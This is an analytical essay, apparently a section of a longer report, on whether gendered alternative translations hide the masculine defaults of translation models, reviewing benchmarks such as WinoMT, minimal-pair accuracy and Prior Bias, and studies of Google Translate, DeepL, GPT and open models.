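The practical argument is that a company can offer alternatives without rebuilding its translation model. Google's rewriter served four source languages this way in 2020. Microsoft described its feature as a "gender debias service" that runs on its own hosted endpoints. Garg and colleagues' process for adding alternatives can run on any translation system's output as well as on training data. They tried it on translations from GPT and M2M, an existing translation model.

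An added layer also leaves the original translation available if the extra step fails. Retraining can affect every translation, even of texts that mention no people, as the small losses of general quality in Apple's tests suggest.

HGAST, a speech translation tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Indore, relies on the same practical argument. The name stands for Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation, and the institute presented the tool on September 29, 2026. It corrects translations from spoken English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, where a verb can show the speaker's gender. For the English "I went", a man would use the Hindi verb form *gaya* and a woman *gayi*. Existing systems often give women the masculine form. The Free Press Journal (2026) describes four steps:

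1. The tool estimates the speaker's gender from the voice.
2. It examines the sentence structure to find the verb form that this gender requires.
3. A language model, restricted to verified word substitutions, corrects the translation.
4. A final check confirms that the meaning, grammar and structure have otherwise stayed the same.

Chandresh Kumar Maurya, who led the work on HGAST, called it a "correction layer" on top of existing systems, according to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026). Mid-Day's *World Translation Day 2026* (2026) adds that developers can integrate it easily, without the cost and delay of retraining.

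Rediff reports that accuracy for female speakers reached 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. These are press figures, and they are the best results, not averages. Testing accuracy only for women is also incomplete, because a tool that made every verb feminine would score 100% but use the wrong gender for every male speaker.

HGAST is good evidence that a layer can correct a model's output, but it chooses one version instead of showing users two. It bases that choice on the speaker's voice, which written text lacks, so its guess is better informed than the model's but still a guess. Conti, Fucci and colleagues warn in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that speech translation can misgender people through "masculine defaults or vocal-based assumptions". A woman with a low voice might still get the masculine *gaya*.

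Other researchers have tried both add-ons and retraining for speech translation. Aggarwal (2024), in *Mitigating gender bias in speech-to-speech translation*, proposed an add-on for English to Hindi and traced part of the problem to training data that often defaults to masculine Hindi. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes training the speech model itself to use cues in the audio. Since retraining is possible, the case for an add-on rests on cost and convenience.

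### What a label discloses

Defenders also answer the charge of masking by arguing that a single translation hides the ambiguity of the source, while the label reveals it. Someone who reads only "He is a doctor" can't know that the Turkish sentence leaves the gender open, but can tell from seeing both versions under the label "Translations are gender-specific". Google explains on its help page that the message "lets you know that there may be more than one correct translation". Even a perfectly balanced model would reveal less if it showed only one translation, because readers would still see one pronoun and no sign that another was possible.

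Showing both versions makes the ambiguity in the text clear but reveals less about the model. The label doesn't indicate which version the model produced first or how often it defaults to "he". Google lists the versions alphabetically, which avoids presenting the default as the better answer but also removes a possible clue to which one it was. Google did disclose the problem in its 2018 announcement, where Kuczmarski wrote that when the model gave only one translation, "it inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". Someone translating a single sentence mainly needs to know that the source is ambiguous, but a researcher measuring the model needs its default translations, which the label doesn't supply.

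### Where the argument stops

The missing-information argument applies only when the source leaves the gender open. Garg and colleagues cite "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", where "her" refers to the doctor, so the Spanish should use the feminine form, *médica*. *Médico* would be an error, and a service that shows both versions still shows one wrong translation. The researchers' rule is that "She is a boss" should produce only *Ella es una jefa*.

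Many sentences mention one person whose gender is clear and another whose gender is not. Rarrick and colleagues give the Turkish sentence *Babası vasiyetinde arabayı ona bıraktı*, "Her father left her the car in his will." *Baba* means "father", so the translation must keep "his", but the person who gets the car could be a man or a woman. When Garg and colleagues rechecked an existing test set of English sentences that specify someone's gender, they found about half also mentioned someone whose gender was unclear.

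Software has to detect whether a person's gender is ambiguous, and it makes mistakes. Apple's detector was right about 90% to 93% of the time, depending on the language pair, when it labeled a person's gender ambiguous, but only 69% to 75% of the time when it labeled someone masculine or feminine. If it wrongly labels a person whose gender is ambiguous as masculine, the user doesn't see an alternative that should have appeared.

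People can also disagree about whether a sentence leaves someone's gender open. Rarrick and colleagues treat names as giving no information about gender, so in their test they accept "her", "his" and "their" in a sentence about Beyza's dinner, although Beyza is usually a woman's name. In a legal sentence such as "A judge must certify that he has familiarized himself with" the rules, "he" may mean any judge, male or female. Garg and colleagues told their annotators not to infer that someone is male from a noun like "actor" alone, but gave them no special rule for pronouns like this "he".

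Sometimes the missing information is in another sentence. Spanish often omits the subject pronoun, so one line of a biography may not indicate whether its subject is a man or a woman even though an earlier line does. Google's *A Dataset for Evaluating Gender Bias in ML Translation Models* reports a test on Wikipedia biographies of people whose gender was known. Models that used the surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translated one sentence at a time. In these texts a better model solves the problem, and showing both versions of each sentence would offer users a choice when only one version is correct.

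## The case that showing both versions hides bias

Critics can agree that a single translation of an ambiguous text is a guess and still object to showing both versions. If a company fixes only what the user sees, the underlying model may keep translating doctors as men and nurses as women, and fewer people will notice. Kayser-Bril made this complaint about Google under the heading "Window dressing" in *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems.

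At its strongest, the complaint consists of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A rewriter leaves the model's preference as it was.
2. The short sentences that people use to expose bias are the ones the company repairs.
3. The preference returns wherever the service shows a single version.
4. The visible repair weakens the pressure to fix the model.

If all four are true, the service does well on the usual tests and badly elsewhere, and its owner has little reason to change it.

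### The preference inside the model

In *Google Translate is biased, and here's how we can fix it!*, a blog post that grew out of a master's module at Cambridge, Rathi (2021) objected that "the model is still biased, even if you can't see it". This is true of Google's 2020 design, because the rewriter Johnson described edits a finished translation and sends nothing back to the model. Fairslator's *Google Translate versus gender bias* describes Google's design the same way. Fairslator is a rival tool that also rewrites finished translations, so its maker does not object to rewriting itself.

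The claim doesn't extend to every service. Google's 2018 tokens and Apple's method both involved retraining the model, and it is unknown how this affected the gender it defaults to. A company can also improve its model while keeping a rewriter. However, Savoldi and colleagues found a consensus in the research that even large language models default to masculine forms.

Rathi also warned that every added component makes a system harder to understand, because the components interact. For example, the bias toward masculine forms in Microsoft's scoring model can block a correct feminine rewrite.

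Rathi would rather retrain the model on a small set of balanced examples. Rathi describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a finished model on 388 sentences, many of them of the form "The [profession] finished [his/her] work". They tested it on WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun reveals a worker's gender. Accuracy in German rose from 60.1% to 78.3%, but general translation quality fell because the new training had partly overwritten the old. To recover that quality, the researchers let the retrained model change only the genders in the original model's output.

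So the best version of this repair also starts from the biased model's translation. It also addresses a different fault, since WinoMT measures whether a model follows the gender stated in the source. Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, points out that balancing the data or the model won't let a system offer several correct translations.

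### The sentences that people test

Most public demonstrations of bias use very short sentences, such as *o bir doktor*, an example Google used when it announced its fix. According to Fairslator, Google's alternatives appear only for "simple textbook-like sentences" such as "I am a doctor". Fairslator suggests trying a longer sentence about a nurse who keeps fighting for a patient after the doctor has stopped. This is a competitor's impression rather than the result of a systematic evaluation, but Savoldi and colleagues also describe the alternatives in Google Translate and DeepL as a feature for simple sentences.

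An innocent explanation is that companies fix the easiest sentences first, and these include the standard demonstrations. Long sentences are harder because they offer more chances for two versions to differ in wording and often mention several people. Savoldi and colleagues cite research in which realistic sentences had more than ten possible versions.

The effect on testing can still be large. Suppose a service shows both versions for 90% of short ambiguous texts and 20% of long ones (invented figures). A tester who uses only short texts will see a single gender 10% of the time. If half of the ambiguous texts that users enter are long, users will see a single gender 45% of the time.

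Kayser-Bril's test shows how little it can take to lose the second version. It used English inputs and French translations:

| English input | French result | Did the English leave the gender open? |
|---|---|---|
| developer | *le développeur* and *la développeuse* | Yes |
| the developer | *le développeur* only | Yes |
| the developer is a woman | masculine only | No |

Adding "the" was enough to remove the feminine form. But Google had announced in December 2018, when Kuczmarski introduced the feature, that for English to French it covered only single words. The test also provides no evidence about Google's rewriter, which Johnson introduced for translation into English from Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian.

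"The developer is a woman" is the most revealing input because the source states the gender. Showing an alternative alongside the masculine job title would only have put the right form beside the wrong one. The error may be milder than it looks, since French speakers do sometimes use a masculine job title for a woman, and *le développeur est une femme* still makes clear that the developer is a woman. Even so, the model produced the masculine noun despite the word "woman" in the source.

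The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, dates the article to 2020. Kayser-Bril wrote that "over two years" had passed since Google's change, which fits that date only if the article appeared in the last weeks of December. It is unclear whether anyone has retested the three inputs since, so the results are evidence only about the service at that time.

Other researchers have recorded similar errors more recently. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) gives a German sentence about a female manager who fired a male cleaner. Google Translate made the manager male, although the German grammar marks her as a woman. Vanmassenhove found the opposite error in June 2023, when Google Translate translated "my husband is a kindergarten teacher" into Dutch using *kleuterjuf*, which means a female teacher.

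Google's repair doesn't catch every familiar demonstration, either. Also in June 2023, Vanmassenhove retranslated ten short Hungarian sentences from a tweet by Dora Vargha. Each begins with *ő*, the Hungarian pronoun for any third person. Google Translate gave one English version of each:

- "She" is beautiful, sews, cooks, is raising a child and bakes cakes.
- "He" is clever, reads, teaches, is researching and makes a lot of money.

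The pronouns divide evenly, five and five, so a simple count would show no bias, but their pairing with activities follows stereotypes. Johnson had announced alternatives for Hungarian and Finnish to English three years earlier. Yet in February 2025, the Finnish sentences about a doctor and a nurse still came back with "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse.

One possible reason is that the Finnish example contains two sentences. Johnson called the rewriter "sentence-level" and listed longer documents as future work. Vanmassenhove doesn't specify whether the Hungarian sentences were entered together or one at a time. The claim about short sentences is therefore only partly right, because they have the best chance of getting both versions, but two in a row may be enough to bring back the old defaults.

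### Where the service shows only one version

Rózsavári (2026), in *La representación de género en la traducción automática*, tested Google Translate from Hungarian into Spanish. Google's 2020 announcement covered Hungarian to English and English to Spanish, but not this pair. Rózsavári typed sentences such as *ő szakács* ("he/she is a cook") and expected a fair service to offer both genders. Google gave only *él es cocinero* ("he is a cook").

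The article lists the translations without totals. Counting them gives:

| Hungarian sentences | Masculine in Spanish | Feminine in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 50 jobs and roles, mostly associated with men | 49 | 1 |
| 19 jobs associated with women | 2 | 17 |
| 50 activities | 34 | 16 |

The second row leaves out five jobs whose Hungarian names contain *nő* ("woman"), so a feminine translation is correct for them. The only feminine result in the first row is "fashion designer".

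The activities follow the stereotypes less closely. Sweeping, vacuuming and washing dishes came out masculine, while cooking and sewing came out feminine. Of two Hungarian verbs for shopping, the one for buying household supplies was translated with "he" and the one for browsing in shops with "she".

Rózsavári chose the words by hand and doesn't date the test, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often Google uses each gender. They do show a strong preference in a language pair where the user got only one version. This supports the claim that the preference returns outside the translations Google has repaired, though "returns" implies that the same model produced both. Google runs more than one model, and nobody has shown that the one behind the repaired translations also produced the Hungarian-English defaults.

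Showing both versions hides the bias from a tester who checks only Hungarian into English, sees two versions and concludes that Google has solved the problem for Hungarian. Someone who translates Hungarian into Spanish and can read both languages can still see the bias.

### The parallel with word embeddings

The best experimental evidence that a repair can hide bias comes from a different technology. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias as:

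bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*)

Here *w*, *he* and *she* are vectors scaled to length one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A large positive value means the word lies closer to "he" than to "she".

Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiasing methods based on this measure. Hard-Debiased edits already trained vectors so that words like "nurse" score zero. GN-GloVe trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single number, which a user can then delete. Both methods greatly reduce the measured bias.

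However, the vectors encode much more than gender. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.2 in the feminine direction (invented figures). Those components contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the similarity. Deleting them leaves 0.56, so the two words remain close. "Nurse" also stays near other jobs that people associate with women, even though it is no longer near "she".

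To find out how much gender information survived, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words by the original measure, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They had a program sort the words into two groups by similarity alone, then checked how well the groups matched the original biases. In a separate test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the gender of 4,000 others. Guessing would score about 50% in both tests.

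| Test | Hard-Debiased: before | Hard-Debiased: after | GN-GloVe: ordinary vectors | GN-GloVe: repaired vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the gender of 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbors were male-biased. The correlation between this count and the word's original bias fell only from 0.741 to 0.686 for Hard-Debiased. For GN-GloVe it was 0.736, compared with 0.773 for ordinary vectors. They concluded that both methods mostly hid the bias.

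The parallel with translation holds for measurement because in both cases engineers choose a definition of bias, build a fix for it and report a large improvement by the same definition. Johnson's bias reduction score, for example, improves whenever the service shows a second version, whichever version the model rates as more likely. Manna and colleagues make a related criticism of standard translation tests, which mostly check whether the gender in the output matches the source. A match can't show whether the model used the context or relied on a stereotype that happened to be right.

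The comparison with debiased word embeddings does not hold because the two repairs have different purposes. Debiasing is meant to remove gender associations from the embeddings, so finding those associations afterward means that it has failed. A rewriter is only meant to supply a missing translation. If a reader gets correct masculine and feminine versions, the rewriter has worked for that text, even if the model is still more likely to produce one of them.

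Embeddings also spread bias in a different way from translations on a web page. Engineers build embeddings into other software, and Gonen and Goldberg feared that a program for screening résumés could learn to favor men because of the gender associations left after debiasing. A person who reads two translations on a web page doesn't pass on the model's preference in this way. Software that takes the single default translation from an API can pass it on, so the comparison with embeddings is closer in that case.

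Gonen and Goldberg's results also weaken the case for repairing the model instead of its output, as some critics want companies to do. GN-GloVe tries to remove gender bias during training, an approach Gonen and Goldberg considered right in principle. Yet the classifier still correctly predicted gender from its vectors 96.53% of the time, more often than from vectors edited after training.

### Pressure to fix the model

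Kayser-Bril, Rathi and Fairslator offer no evidence that a visible fix has reduced pressure on companies, though the claim is plausible. Embarrassing screenshots give a company a reason to act, and showing a second translation makes them harder to produce.

Vanmassenhove comes closest to making this case, in a warning about ChatGPT. In mid-2023, she asked the chatbot, then running GPT-3.5, to translate 50 English sentences into Italian with every possible gender alternative. Only 16 of the results were correct and complete. Half lacked valid alternatives, and the missing ones were always feminine. Errors appeared in 17. For a sentence about "my mother", ChatGPT added versions about a father, a brother and a sister. Vanmassenhove warned that users "might become complacent" when answers seem to handle gender well. She didn't measure whether anyone did, and the warning concerned a chatbot that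 has since changed a great deal.

Rathi's post also quotes Prates and colleagues, who took Google's change as a sign that companies could debias translation tools, "dropping the need for resorting to a balanced training set". So at least one research team saw less need to fix the training data because Google had changed how it displayed translations. This single remark doesn't show that any company did less work.

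Published research suggests the opposite. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) called work on the model itself "largely unexplored", but they were contrasting the model's design with its training data and didn't link the gap to gendered alternatives. The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues found that the number of papers on gender in machine translation rose markedly between 2019 and 2023, just after Google's launch. The slight fall in 2024 probably reflects a move toward studying bias in language models generally. Of the papers proposing remedies, ten used special training and nine further trained an existing model, compared with ten that used rewriters.

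Academic papers are a poor measure of what happens inside Google, so this evidence doesn't refute the claim that showing both versions reduces pressure to fix the model's bias. The claim is still a conjecture, though. A better test would compare default translations over time in language pairs with and without alternatives. If the claim is right, the defaults should improve more slowly where users see both versions. However, companies may give their most popular language pairs both the alternatives and the best models, which would skew the comparison.

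### Effect and intention

A tester could show that the finished page masks the model's bias by comparing it with the model's translations. Translations can't prove that the company intended the masking, which would mean it wanted people to think it had fixed more than it had.

Kayser-Bril wrote that it was "unclear whether such efforts were made in earnest". The evidence was that the feature treated "developer" and "the developer" differently, but Google had disclosed that limitation at launch. Google Research called the 2018 feature a "first step" and listed the languages and types of text it covered. Johnson later reported how many eligible texts the original design had missed. Even Fairslator, a competitor, describes Google as "not too secretive" about its methods.

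These disclosures are evidence against deliberate deception, but not decisive evidence. They appeared in blog posts that most users of the website will never read, and the labels on the page show that the text is ambiguous but not which gender the model defaults to. A company can also benefit from a flattering impression it never planned to create. None of these critics cites stronger evidence of intent, such as an internal record showing that Google chose which sentences to fix because testers used them, or dropped a better model because the display had reduced complaints.

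## Whether the model underneath is still biased

In 2020 Google reported that it had reduced bias by at least 90% in translations from Hungarian, Finnish and Persian into English. In 2026, Murillo and colleagues found that every system they tested on Basque, including Google Translate, favored masculine forms. The languages differ, but both results could be true of the same service at the same time, because the researchers meant different things by "bias".

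Some definitions of bias don't overlap. Johnson at Google calls a translation biased if it states a gender that the source left open. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as relying on learned associations instead of the context, and covers only people whose gender the source states. A mistranslated job title can therefore never count as biased under both definitions. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) calls it "bias" when a translation adds a gender and an "error" when it changes one. Vanmassenhove co-wrote both papers, so the definitions differ even within one researcher's work.

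Three separate faults are involved:

| Sense of "bias" | What happens | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified gender choice | The translation states a gender that the source left open | *o bir doktor* becomes "He is a doctor" | Google's bias reduction |
| Skewed default | Over many ambiguous texts, the model favors one gender or follows stereotypes | "He" in 90 of 100 ambiguous sentences | Prior Bias, pronoun counts |
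| Ignored gender cue | The source states the gender and the translation gets it wrong | German *die Managerin*, a woman, becomes Spanish *el gerente*, a man | WinoMT accuracy, minimal pair accuracy |

One translation is enough to show the first or third fault, but detecting a skewed default requires counting many translations, because a balanced model and one that never produces "she" could both output "He is a doctor".

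Defenders of gendered alternatives mostly use the first sense. Critics who object that a rewriter leaves the model's preference unchanged use the second, but some of their best examples fit the third.

### Why Google's score equals coverage

As a formula, Johnson's bias reduction score is:

R = (B_old − B_new) / B_old

B is the share of ambiguous texts for which the service states a single gender.

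Suppose the old system always picked a gender, so B_old = 1. The new service shows both versions for a share *c* of the ambiguous texts, which is its coverage, and a single gendered translation for the rest. B_new is then 1 − *c*, and:

R = (1 − (1 − *c*)) / 1 = *c*

So the bias reduction equals the coverage, *c*. This also holds if the old system already used "they" for some texts, provided that *c* is the coverage of the remaining texts.

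The formula doesn't include the model's preference for "he" or "she". The table below shows three hypothetical models, each given 1,000 ambiguous texts in a service with 95% coverage, assuming the service misses masculine and feminine translations equally often.

| Model's default | Texts shown in both versions | "He" alone | "She" alone | Bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" half the time | 950 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
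| "He" 90% of the time | 950 | 45 | 5 | 95% |
| Always "he" | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95% |

On Google's test for Turkish, the score rose from 60% with the first design to 95% with the rewriter, so the number of ambiguous texts with only one gender fell from about 400 in every 1,000 to about 50. Users benefit from that whether or not the model is still biased, but the score is not evidence either way about whether it is.

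### Testing whether a model follows a gender cue

The standard test for the third fault is WinoMT. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced this set of 3,888 English sentences, drawn from two earlier collections. Nearly all of them contain a pronoun that reveals one person's gender, as in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation."

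The scoring is automatic:

1. The system under test translates every sentence.
2. An alignment program finds the word in the translation that corresponds to "doctor".
3. A grammar analyzer determines whether that word is masculine or feminine.
4. The scoring program compares the result with the gender in the English sentence.

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the two match. Human annotators agreed with the automatic gender labels 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time.

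WinoMT has equal numbers of sentences that fit job stereotypes and sentences that go against them, according to US employment figures. In 2019 Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish was 53.1%, and it scored 21.3 points higher on the stereotypical sentences than on the others. When Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before each woman's job title and "handsome" before each man's, Google's Spanish accuracy rose to 63.5%. The pronoun had already established the person's gender, so the adjective should have made no difference. The model was evidently responding to words it associated with women and men.

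Even a perfect translator might not reach 100%, because some job titles have only one form in some languages. Stanovsky and colleagues mention Spanish *sastre* ("tailor"), which has no feminine form.

A more serious weakness is that a model can be right by relying on a stereotype. To exclude such lucky answers, Manna and colleagues introduced minimal pair accuracy in 2025. They put WinoMT sentences into pairs that differ only in the pronoun:

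- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **she** knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **he** knows a lot about books.

An Italian translation of the first should have *la bibliotecaria* and of the second *il bibliotecario*. The model gets credit only if both are right. Some simple strategies show how much stricter this is:

| How the model picks a gender | Accuracy on single sentences | Minimal pair accuracy |
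|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 0% |
| Always the stereotype for the job | 50% | 0% |
| At random | 50% | 25% |
| By the pronoun | 100% | 100% |

Manna and colleagues tested three older open translation models from English into Italian. The weakest, OPUS-MT, had an ordinary accuracy of 42.6% but a minimal pair accuracy of only 6.1%. The strongest, mBART, scored 60.9% and 38.5%. Choosing genders at random would give a minimal pair accuracy of about 25%. A model scores below that when it usually gives a job the same gender whatever the pronoun.

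### Measuring the default itself

Neither kind of accuracy measures what a model does when the source gives no gender. Manna and colleagues added a third measure, Prior Bias, for this case in their March 2026 study of sentences that refer to workers only as "they". They made the test sentences by replacing the pronouns in WinoMT with forms of "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." Prior Bias is the split between masculine and feminine job titles in the translations, excluding translations in which the software detects no gender.

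The study covers English-to-Italian translation and compares three stages of one open model, each with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Llama 2 is a general language model. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in single languages and on texts paired with their translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of requests and good responses for translation tasks.

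| Measure | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT accuracy | 48.9% | 47.4% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy for men | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy for women | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Minimal pair accuracy | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Masculine share with "they" (Prior Bias) | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

TowerInstruct's 58.6% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because its minimal pair accuracy is only 36.7%. The two figures come from slightly different sets of sentences, but that doesn't explain the gap, because TowerInstruct was right about 63% of the time on the sentences that make up the pairs. Many of those correct answers must have come from sentences whose partner it got wrong.

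The Prior Bias results show a preference for masculine forms that stereotyping alone does not explain. About half of the paired sentences concern jobs that women mostly do in the United States, so a model that followed the stereotype for each job would use masculine forms about half the time. All three models used them far more often. Llama 2 and TowerBase never translated "mechanic" with the feminine *la meccanica*, even when the pronoun was "she".

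Manna and colleagues tested open models because they needed to see the models' internal workings as well as their output, so the results don't show the defaults of Google Translate or DeepL. They do show that a developer can change a default. More translation data had almost no effect, but instruction tuning cut the masculine share by ten percentage points and more than doubled accuracy for women. Accuracy for men fell by about five points, so part of the improvement came from moving errors from women to men.

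The automatic scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The software couldn't detect a gender in 9% to 13% of the WinoMT translations, and the accuracy score counts all of these as wrong.

### Better use of context with a stronger default

A follow-up paper, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, November 2026), found less clearly positive results for instruction tuning. It extended the test to Spanish, French and German and added a second base model, Gemma 2. Two translation models, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, are tuned versions of Gemma 2. The ranges below cover all four target languages.

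| Model | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine share with "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (base) | 12.9–20.4% | 81.4–87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3–46.5% | 73.3–77.7% |
| Gemma 2 (base) | 10.2–23.9% | 83.7–87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2–72.2% | 69.1–78.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3–87.0% | 89.1–92.8% |

TowerPlus was the best model at following pronouns and also had the strongest masculine default. In Spanish, it got both sentences right in 87% of the pairs, yet when the pronoun was "they", 92.8% of the job titles were masculine. A company could report excellent results on following gender cues while its skewed default got worse. These results involved no rewriter or second translation, so a good score can hide a skewed default even in the model's unaltered output.

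GemmaX2 and TowerPlus were both tuned from Gemma 2, but tuning moved their masculine defaults in opposite directions. In Spanish, Gemma 2 used masculine forms 87.4% of the time, GemmaX2 73.4% and TowerPlus 92.8%. So tuning can reduce the masculine default, but it doesn't always, even when it greatly improves the use of context.

Manna and colleagues also looked for the reason inside the models. Language models have hundreds of attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly they responded to "he" or "she" while the model was writing the job title. They then switched off the highest-ranked heads and checked whether the wrong article, such as Italian *il* instead of *la*, became more likely than the right one. They used only sentence pairs that the model had originally translated correctly.

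| Model, English to Italian | Heads switched off | Feminine changed to masculine | Masculine changed to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

Switching off up to 20 heads at random had little effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. Manna and colleagues conclude that the models tend to write the masculine form unless a cue such as "she" overrides it. When the heads that carry the cue are switched off, feminine translations often revert to masculine, while masculine ones don't change. This is direct evidence that a model can keep a masculine default even when its translations are correct. The experiment doesn't rule out that other parts of the model carry the masculine cue, which would also make masculine translations harder to disrupt.

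In an example from the same paper, dated July 26, 2026, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine *la governante* in two sentences, one with "he" and one with "she". The example is not ideal because the masculine *il governante* usually means someone who governs a country, so a good translator would have had to choose a different word.

### Defaults in commercial services and chatbots

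Murillo and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence on the gender defaults of systems that people use. They translated WinoMT into Basque, where "he" and "she" become the same pronoun, and removed the duplicates this created, leaving 1,827 sentences that mention occupations without indicating gender. Fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate and three Basque services, translated these sentences into Spanish, and 14 of the systems also translated them into French. A language model then extracted the job titles, and was correct 95.5% of the time in a manual check of 100 sentences.

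Every system favored masculine forms in both languages. Murillo and colleagues compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country from July 2025, using a score called GRAPE:

GRAPE-M = (masculine share of the translations / share of men in the job) − 1

A score of 0 means the share of masculine forms equals the share of men in the occupation, and 1 means it is twice as large. For housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, the score over all systems was 23.4 in Spanish, which means more than 80% of the translations were masculine. Receptionists and hairdressers, also mostly women, had scores of 7.7 and 5.9. These scores are best read as approximate, since the one for cashiers, 6.9, is slightly higher than the formula allows. Nurse was the only occupation that several models translated mostly in the feminine.

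Stereotypes still had some influence. The researchers correlated each system's gender shares with the employment figures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was more likely to use a feminine form for jobs that more women do, but it strongly preferred the masculine overall. A higher correlation isn't necessarily better for users, because a system can't determine one person's gender from employment averages.

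*Translate With Care* covers the opposite situation, in which translating into English requires choosing a pronoun. Its 3,950 items are in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Each mentions two people, one male and one female, and then uses a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. One Turkish item reads *Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor*, "Sally and Adam are rivals. He/she runs faster." Google Translate and GPT-4 both wrote "He runs faster", which tells English readers that Adam is the faster runner, though the Turkish pronoun could refer to either person.

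The dataset has 1,593 items of this kind, where a stereotype might influence the choice. Google Translate used "he" in 75.3% of them and "she" in 19.5%. A 2023 version of GPT-4 used "he" in 60.2%, "she" in 22.3% and "they" in most of the rest. The imbalance varied with the subject:

| Subject of the sentence | "He" per "she", Google Translate | "He" per "she", GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 5.9 | 4.3 |
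| Traditionally masculine traits | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Professional success | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Physical ability | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Traditionally feminine traits | 2.8 | 1.5 |

"He" was more common in every row, including the last. As with the Basque jobs, stereotypes changed the size of the gap between masculine and feminine but did not reverse it.

Another 1,567 items contain a clue to the right answer. In one Indonesian example, an uncle is an astronaut, an aunt is a chef, and "he/she" often prepares food in zero gravity. The pronoun must refer to the uncle, but Google Translate and GPT-4 both wrote "she", apparently linking food with the chef. Over all these items, GPT-4 was right 89.3% of the time and Google Translate 55.5%. "He" is correct in about 52% of them, so Google did little better than a program that always writes "he". It wrote "he" 85.2% of the time. Like TowerPlus, GPT-4 was good at using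 clues but still strongly preferred "he" when there were none.

The researchers also retrained a model, mBART, on 5,430 examples to write "one" whenever the source doesn't settle the gender, as in "One runs faster." On the test items where a stereotype might influence the pronoun, the share of neutral pronouns rose from 0.7% to 93.4%. By Google's formula, that is a bias reduction of about 93%, similar to the rewriter's, but without a second translation.

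"One runs faster" is stiff English, and the retrained model scored lower on an automatic measure of general translation quality in all six languages. Even so, the result shows that a developer can make the model itself less likely to choose a gender the source doesn't specify when the target language has a neutral form.

Only the Basque results and the "Sally and Adam" items are relevant to gendered alternatives, because their source sentences do not specify gender.

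### When the source already states the gender

*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* measures an error that offering a second translation can't fix. Its test set, WinoMTDE, contains 288 German sentences, half about a woman and half about a man. German usually marks gender on the job title itself, as in *die Managerin*, so a translation system doesn't need to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The 2025 study tested five commercial services and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, on translating the sentences into seven languages. The table gives the accuracy of four of the systems.

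| From German into | Google Translate | Microsoft Translator | DeepL | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 66.8% | 62.0% | 83.1% | 95.8% |
| French | 64.2% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 89.4% |
| Italian | 52.0% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 75.5% |
| Ukrainian | 46.5% | 48.2% | 54.7% | 69.6% |
| Russian | 42.7% | 46.4% | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| Arabic | 55.2% | 54.0% | not available | 83.3% |
| Hebrew | 64.5% | 65.4% | not available | 78.1% |

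Google's accuracy in Spanish was 15.6 points higher for people in jobs typical of their gender than for people in other jobs. Most systems also did better with men than with women.

The low scores for Russian and Ukrainian overstate the problem. As in WinoMT, a translation counts as wrong when the scoring software can't detect its gender, which happened more often here than in earlier studies. But GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8% in Spanish with the same software, so scoring problems can't easily explain Google's 66.8%. A language model did better than the dedicated services in every language, which suggests that changing the model can fix many of these errors. Google began using Gemini for some text translation about ten months after the study appeared, and its results may have improved since.

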